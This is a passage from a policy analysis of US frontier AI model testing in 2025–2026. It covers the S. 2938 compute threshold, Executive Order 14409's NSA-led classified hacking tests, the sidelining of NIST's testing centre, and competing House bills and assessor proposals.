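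The senators may also have chosen DOE for political reasons. They wanted compulsory testing, and Lutnick had said that Commerce wouldn't regulate AI models. But the energy secretary served the same President, and less than three months later DOE signed agreements with several of the companies it would have tested.

The bill doesn't mention NIST or CAISI, which could presumably have kept testing the same models separately. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee, which oversees NIST, rather than the Energy Committee, which had approved the Department of Energy AI Act in 2024.

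#### Early responses

Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had also supported the House version of the Department of Energy AI Act, welcomed the new bill. Its president, Brad Carson, praised the bill's transparency and accountability measures without commenting on the choice of DOE, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*. The bill's mandatory requirements got more attention than its choice of DOE. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* contrasted the bill with earlier voluntary commitments.

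FedScoop, Nextgov and Axios did not quote any AI companies in their reports. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* did note the White House's warnings that regulation could hurt innovation and help China. Companies would probably dislike most that DOE could demand their weights and training data while working closely with their competitors.

### Does the 10²⁶ threshold still catch frontier models?

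By the end of 2026, S. 2938's definition of an advanced system was out of date. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to the passage quoted by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, many of the models used "considerably less", and the count includes the later stages of training. Under the bill, Anthropic could have released every model below the 10²⁶ threshold without telling DOE.

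The threshold might still cover the most capable models. In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Kaplan's statement is consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, having exceeded it. If they did, DOE would have seen Anthropic's strongest models but missed many of those close behind. The threshold also favors companies that train more efficiently. Anthropic believes it is more efficient than its rivals, so a rival might have to submit a weaker model while Anthropic released a stronger one without submitting it.

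MIRI had anticipated this problem in its 2024 letter. It estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations can be matched *t* months later with

C(t) = 10²⁶ × 2^(−t/8).

C would have fallen to about 3 × 10²⁵ in the 14 months between the bill's introduction and Kaplan's statement. After the programme's seven years, it would be about 7 × 10²², less than a thousandth of the threshold.

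MIRI wanted the regulator to be able to change the threshold quickly. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it, which is about as hard as passing a new law. This would stop an overzealous secretary from extending compulsory testing to small developers, but it could also leave DOE with a threshold that everyone knew was wrong.

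Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had called a threshold of 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported California's AI safety bill SB 53, and that it has proposed 10²⁵ for large developers since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). At MIRI's rate, this tenfold cut would offset only a little more than two years of progress.

McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research. MIRI agreed in principle that capability would be a better criterion, but noted that no one knows what a model can do until it has been trained. That is a serious problem for rules about training but a smaller one for rules about release, because testers can examine a finished model before the public gets it. Congress could use a low computing threshold to decide which developers have to submit their models,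 then use quick tests to decide which models need a long examination.

### The testing agency and the power to compel

S. 2938 combines two separate questions: which agency should test models, and whether developers should have to cooperate. Members of Congress have proposed every combination of answers:

| Department | Voluntary for developers | Compulsory for developers |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce | American Leadership in AI Act (2026) | Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024) |
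| DOE | Department of Energy AI Act (2024) | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) |

The American Leadership in AI Act is especially strict about keeping testing voluntary. It would give NIST no new enforcement power and require no company to share data. If a company did provide information for CAISI's work, no agency could use it to regulate that company.

Most of what S. 2938 would add to current testing comes from making it compulsory. With the same legal powers, Commerce could also demand a model's weights before release. DOE can't demand them today, and moving the testing centre there wouldn't change that. Supporters of the bill could accept Commerce as the tester and still keep most of it, and supporters of DOE could give the department the work without the fines and the ban.

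Making testing mandatory would strengthen the case for DOE, though. While testing is voluntary, NIST's good relations with developers are a major reason to keep it at NIST. Those relations would matter less if the law required companies to cooperate, and a tester could publish a harsh report without risking its access to the next model. Secure storage would matter more, because a developer could no longer refuse to send its weights to a site it considered unsafe.

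DOE's partnerships would become a bigger problem if its tests could delay a partner's product. If NIST's tests could do the same, NIST could no longer tell companies that it doesn't regulate them, as it always has been able to. Romney's group dealt with that by giving the legal power to a separate office in Commerce.

Congress could also give enforcement powers to another department. Lieu's American Leadership in AI Act would leave CAISI without them, but he is also sponsoring a bill that would let Homeland Security order companies to shut down AI models in certain emergencies, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported. Similarly, NNSA could test models for nuclear risks while another agency decides whether they can be released.

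### The status of S. 2938

The bill tracker Legisletter's page, *S. 2938*, lists no action after the referral to committee in September 2025. A year later, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote. They cited recent incidents in which swarms of AI agents had hacked public websites, and argued that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

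By late September, neither Congress nor Trump seemed likely to act on AI's dangers before the November election, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House wouldn't act on AI before a recess that lasted until after the election, and Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that S. 2938 has received a vote or that a later draft has incorporated it. Unless Congress passes it first, the bill will expire on January 3, 2027, along with the TEST AI Act of 2025 and the American Leadership in AI Act.

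## 2026: the NSA takes the classified role and Congress reconsiders the testing centre's home

In June 2026, while S. 2938 waited in committee, President Trump ordered classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities and gave the deciding role to the National Security Agency (NSA). By then the testing centre at NIST was losing influence, even though it had more agreements with developers than ever.

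### The May agreements

On May 5 the centre, still called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before and after release. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, it had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. Five leading American developers had now agreed to let NIST's staff test their models, a level of access no other civilian agency could match.

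The announcement disappeared within days. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that by May 11 the link led to an error message and later to the centre's home page. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) cited a source who said the centre's staff were told to take the page down but not why. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, cited a Washington Post report that attributed the removal to "sensitivity" at the White House. The centre kept testing models, so the agreements apparently survived.

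The sensitivity came from a dispute about who should do the testing. Anthropic's Mythos Preview could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, and Anthropic had held it back from the public so that about 150 organisations could start fixing them. Defense One (2026) reported that the NSA was already testing Mythos. It also cited the Post's report that Commerce officials were resisting a White House proposal for an AI evaluation centre inside the intelligence community. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described another plan, which predated Mythos, under which the Pentagon would have led safety testing of AI used by federal, state and local governments.

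Each side had a reasonable claim. The spy agencies know a great deal about hacking, while CAISI had a head start in testing models, as Lawfare pointed out. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) reported that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to get early access to models that could be used for hacking, but that he wanted Commerce involved too. The press accounts of the dispute show no sign that DOE made a bid.

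### What Executive Order 14409 set up

Trump signed the order on June 2. He had called off a signing ceremony in May, hours before it was due to start, because he disliked parts of an earlier version. That version would have given the government 90 days with each model. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) describes the cut to 30 days as a victory for David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar. Sacks also kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted it compulsory, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

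Section 3 of the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three bodies 60 days to build the testing scheme: the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that protects civilian networks. They had to consult several White House officials and the commerce secretary, who would act through NIST's director, and to coordinate with "other agencies, as appropriate". Section 3 doesn't name DOE, so the department could take part only under that phrase.

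The first of the scheme's two parts is a classified benchmarking process that measures "advanced cyber capabilities" and sets the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models are covered after consulting the national cyber director, the President's science adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, others at the Pentagon. This list omits NIST, whose director has a say in how the process works but no guaranteed say in which models it covers.

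The other part is a voluntary framework, under which a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model it is still developing counts as covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days;
- work with the government to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early to strengthen their defences.

In the Federal Register text, the 30 days end at the planned release to the trusted partners, so the public might get the model later. News reports, however, generally described the 30 days as coming before public release. Thirty days is enough for question tests but could be tight for long agent tests, since testers also need time to install the model and study the results.

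Breaking Defense reported an objection from Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, that developers can decline to give the government access but can't decline the label. A developer can't see the secret benchmark or contest the result, and the government shares its assessments only "as appropriate". Still, the order attaches no penalty to the label, so a covered developer can refuse to hand over its model and release it anyway.

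The order also rules out reading section 3 as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, had pushed for this language, according to Axios. The provision doesn't stop Congress from passing a licensing law or take away powers that agencies have under other laws.

The administration soon used one of those other powers when Commerce blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models under export controls, which govern what American companies may supply to foreigners. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, warned that developers who ignored the government's concerns after a test could face legal and financial retaliation, and that the administration might act before its own 30 days were up. A company that fears this may not feel free to refuse a test. But the export-control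 power belongs to Commerce, and neither the NSA nor DOE would gain it by running the tests.

The order provided no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order left unclear what resources the agencies would have and which organisations would do the technical work. DOE's laboratories could therefore work as contractors or hosts, even though the order doesn't name the department.

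### The August framework and DOE's part in it

A White House official said the agencies had finished the framework by the deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). On August 4 the White House went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but had no plans to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The framework was still secret on September 10 (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

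Most public details of the framework come from people who described the meetings in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the 30 days, the government would keep the models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and log who did. Various officials would take part in the review, rather than a single agency. The White House encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the versions they planned to release. This makes the results more relevant to the public version but leaves less time to fix any problems the testers find.

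The framework's exclusion of open-weight models is a serious gap. A company can withdraw a closed model but not published weights, so testing before release matters most for open-weight models.

DOE has no publicly known role in the framework. The "various administration officials" could include some from DOE, and the government might keep the models at DOE's secure sites, but Axios's sources didn't say where the models would go. The closest DOE comes to a role is its task, under the June national security memorandum, of helping companies protect their models. The Congressional Research Service describes this work as supporting the order's objectives, but protecting models from theft is separate from testing what they can do.

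The NSA has been much more open about its ambitions. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August that "we want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). He said the agency was in extensive talks with leading developers but didn't name them.

### Was the reason hacking?

The order was a setback for DOE's supporters. They had argued since 2023 that classified tests need cleared experts and secure computers, and that DOE had both. The White House evidently agreed about the need, but it chose the NSA, which also has both. Secure facilities alone are therefore a weaker argument for DOE than they seemed when NIST was the only alternative.

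The focus on hacking explains much of the decision to give the NSA the classified role. The order's benchmark measures only hacking, and Mythos had alarmed officials. The NSA breaks into foreign computer networks, so it knows which software flaws are most useful to an attacker and which ones defenders have missed. It has secret knowledge about hacking, as NNSA does about nuclear weapons. If the White House was assigning each classified test to the agency with the relevant secret knowledge, nuclear tests would stay with NNSA.

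But that rule would also limit DOE to a narrow role. The White House didn't give DOE a named part in testing models for hacking, even though DOE had listed cyber threats among the subjects of its own model testing in 2024 and its laboratories study attacks on the power grid.

There are also signs that the intelligence agencies' role could grow beyond hacking. The proposed AI evaluation centre that Commerce resisted in May was apparently not limited to one subject. The June memorandum made the NSA and the director of national intelligence responsible for standard test methods in national security. The August framework, as Axios described it, refers to national security risks in general. Reuters reported that in October Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar, to coordinate the government's efforts to keep the country's lead in AI.

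Convenience might influence where models are tested as much as any formal decision. Once a developer has agreed terms with the government and its model is running in a secure environment, the quickest way to test it for other dangers is to bring the experts there. Moving it to a DOE laboratory would require another security review and create another copy to guard.

The NSA might host nuclear tests under the same arrangement, but NNSA's staff would still have to write the questions and mark the answers.

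Biology and chemistry are harder to predict, because no single agency dominates either subject. The unclassified work has stayed at NIST. DualChem, a benchmark Scale AI developed with the centre, has 600 questions on chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry as the first subject. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have harmful uses.

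A classified test could start from the most worrying of those answers and check whether the recipe would work. DOE has chemists who could judge that, as do the Pentagon and Homeland Security. The order doesn't assign this work to anyone, and the White House, which chose the NSA for the hacking tests, might choose the Pentagon's chemical defence specialists for nerve agents. DOE's secure buildings didn't win it the hacking tests, so its best chance of getting the chemical work is to show results in chemistry before another agency does.

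### How far the White House sidelined the centre

The centre's leadership problems had begun before the order. The White House removed Collin Burns in April, and Chris Fall took over as director but resigned after a few months. On August 13 Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, wrote to Lutnick about the centre's "lack of permanent leadership" (Khanna, 2026). In November the centre still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in, according to ABC News.

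The order didn't mention the centre, and Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) reported that a Commerce spokesperson declined to answer questions about this. A week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that the administration was reining in the centre. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, then wrote to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, about reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its findings. Budd (2026) praised the NSA's expertise and didn't ask the White House to take the hacking tests away from the agency. He wanted the centre to keep working alongside the NSA and to publish where possible, partly because its reports warned businesses about security flaws in Chinese models.

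#### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

The centre's small part in the decisions on Mythos and Fable is the clearest evidence of its weakness. Transformer reported that Fall received a briefing on the technical capabilities, and that his staff seem to have tested the model days before it went offline. But the decision came out of a struggle among people close to the President, including Sacks, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Lutnick, whose department formally imposed the block, apparently had less influence. The centre also had little part in the administration's decisions to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

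This is a serious problem for government testing, but moving the centre to DOE wouldn't obviously solve it. The energy secretary doesn't appear in Transformer's account of who shaped these decisions. Even with an excellent report on Mythos, a tester at DOE might still have had to persuade Wiles and Bessent to read it.

#### What changed by December

The halt to publication was less complete than early reports suggested. The centre published its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, a model released on June 16, a week after the Journal's story. Officials may have made an exception for a Chinese model because bad results would not embarrass an American company. Even so, Khanna complained in August that the centre had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. With NIST's November draft on uplift, the centre has started to publish methods again, but these don't show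 what it has found in unreleased American models.

The centre was renamed CAISSI because Trump ordered the whole government to call AI "Super Intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) reports that the order also had NASA hurrying to change its communications and digital systems. The new name changed little, as the tasks on NIST's page for the centre are nearly the same as those Lutnick announced in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

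In October, the White House planned a more important change: it would bring in three of the centre's senior officials, who would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that Lutnick had invited both men about six months earlier to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with Commerce and wanted the centre's leaders closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions.

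Supporters of the change think it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, ABC News reported. It might also address the weakness that the Mythos decision exposed, because someone who works for the President's science adviser is more likely to be included in such discussions. But the centre would be less independent. A finding that a popular American model is dangerous would go first to officials whose job includes promoting American AI, and the centre has no director of its own to press the finding.

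The centre also has some part in the new testing scheme. Transformer mentioned reports over the summer that it would play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards, and Reuters wrote in October that it had a role in the framework for testing models before release. Neither explained what it would do. Most likely, the centre's staff would help run the models while the NSA kept control of the secret benchmark and the final decision.

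### Congress and the centre's home

The centre's problems gave Congress a reason to establish it in law. H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would do so and keep the centre in NIST. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text for the committee's June session, would establish it as the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. The centre's legal basis would expire five years after enactment.

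The bill would let the centre sign voluntary agreements for both classified and unclassified tests, covering hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. This would legally end the limit to unclassified work that Lutnick set in 2025. But the centre would still need DOE's help with nuclear secrets, and the bill doesn't provide secure rooms or require DOE to lend its own. The centre's director would have to consult the energy secretary, the Pentagon, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. The bill names the director of national intelligence and CISA, but not DOE, among the bodies that would help define which AI systems the centre covers.

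Other provisions respond to what went wrong in 2026. The White House would have to include the director in its interagency discussions of AI policy. The director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council and decide whether to publish an evaluation. The centre could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal pay rules, at up to the vice president's salary. Nobody would have to act on a finding, because the bill gives the centre no regulatory power and prevents governments from using information a company shares to regulate that company.

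Some lawmakers tried to raise the centre's authorisation towards $100 million, but a House rule kept it below a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, Transformer reported. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, expected that with $20 million the centre could do much the same work as now, "a little bit better, and a little bit more".

#### The talk of DOE, War or State

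H.R. 9363 would also allow, but not require, the commerce secretary to study whether to move the centre to another part of the Commerce Department or make it a separate agency there. The study would not cover moving the centre to another department.

Two people familiar with the broader House Science Committee talks behind this clause told Transformer that some lawmakers had considered moving the centre to DOE, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) or the State Department. Their main complaint was that Commerce's role in promoting economic growth could conflict with putting safety first. In their view, DOE had national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, the Department of War could offer expertise in military uses of AI, and the State Department could offer expertise in diplomacy.

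The complaint about Commerce is fair, but DOE's agreement with AI companies is an odd reason to prefer DOE, since it gives DOE a similar conflict of interest. Moving the centre to the Department of War would put it in the same department as the NSA and make it easier to combine classified and unclassified tests. It would also make a department that had a bitter dispute with Anthropic responsible for testing Anthropic's models. The State Department knows foreign governments well, but its diplomats lack the technical expertise to write or grade a test on nerve agents.

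This is thin evidence of support for a move to DOE. It rests on two unnamed people and doesn't identify any lawmaker who favoured DOE or any bill that would make the move. Transformer itself concluded that the centre wouldn't leave NIST any time soon, let alone Commerce. In early December the centre was still at NIST, under the name CAISSI. H.R. 9363 will expire on January 3, 2027, unless it becomes law first.

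#### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, drafted a more ambitious alternative, the Great American AI Act. The bill would take the centre out of NIST but keep it in Commerce, and authorise $100 million for it. The centre would license and oversee independent organisations that audit AI models. Frontier developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow its recommendations, according to Transformer.

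Moving the centre out of NIST makes sense under this plan, because licensing auditors is close to regulation and NIST's good relations with companies depend partly on its staying out of regulation. The plan also shows that lawmakers can deal with NIST's limits without turning to DOE. Its weakness is that a company could pay for an audit, ignore it and release the model. Most Democrats objected to how broadly the draft would override state AI laws, and their opposition all but ended its chances in this Congress. By the summer its sponsors hadn't introduced it and were trying to pass parts of it separately.

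#### Outside assessors for the NSA's tests

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026), Mingyan Liu proposes leaving the NSA in charge but having independent assessors check its work. Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The Defense Department would appoint FFRDCs as the assessors, cleared federal agencies would keep the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners.

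Liu names four candidates: MITRE's national security centre, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. All four have Defense Department contracts, secure facilities and experience in AI and hacking. Liu argues that they would have no stake in the result because they don't depend on developers' money. That makes them independent of the companies but less independent of the NSA, which is part of the department that would appoint them.

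None of Liu's four candidates is a DOE laboratory, although most DOE laboratories are also FFRDCs, and several have the clearances and computers for the work. The DOE laboratories' partnerships with AI companies would make it harder for them to meet Liu's test of having no stake in the outcome, but they wouldn't depend on the Defense Department in the same way as the four candidates. Livermore or Sandia could therefore be a useful second assessor for the NSA's benchmark, provided the people checking a model had no part in the laboratory's work with its developer.
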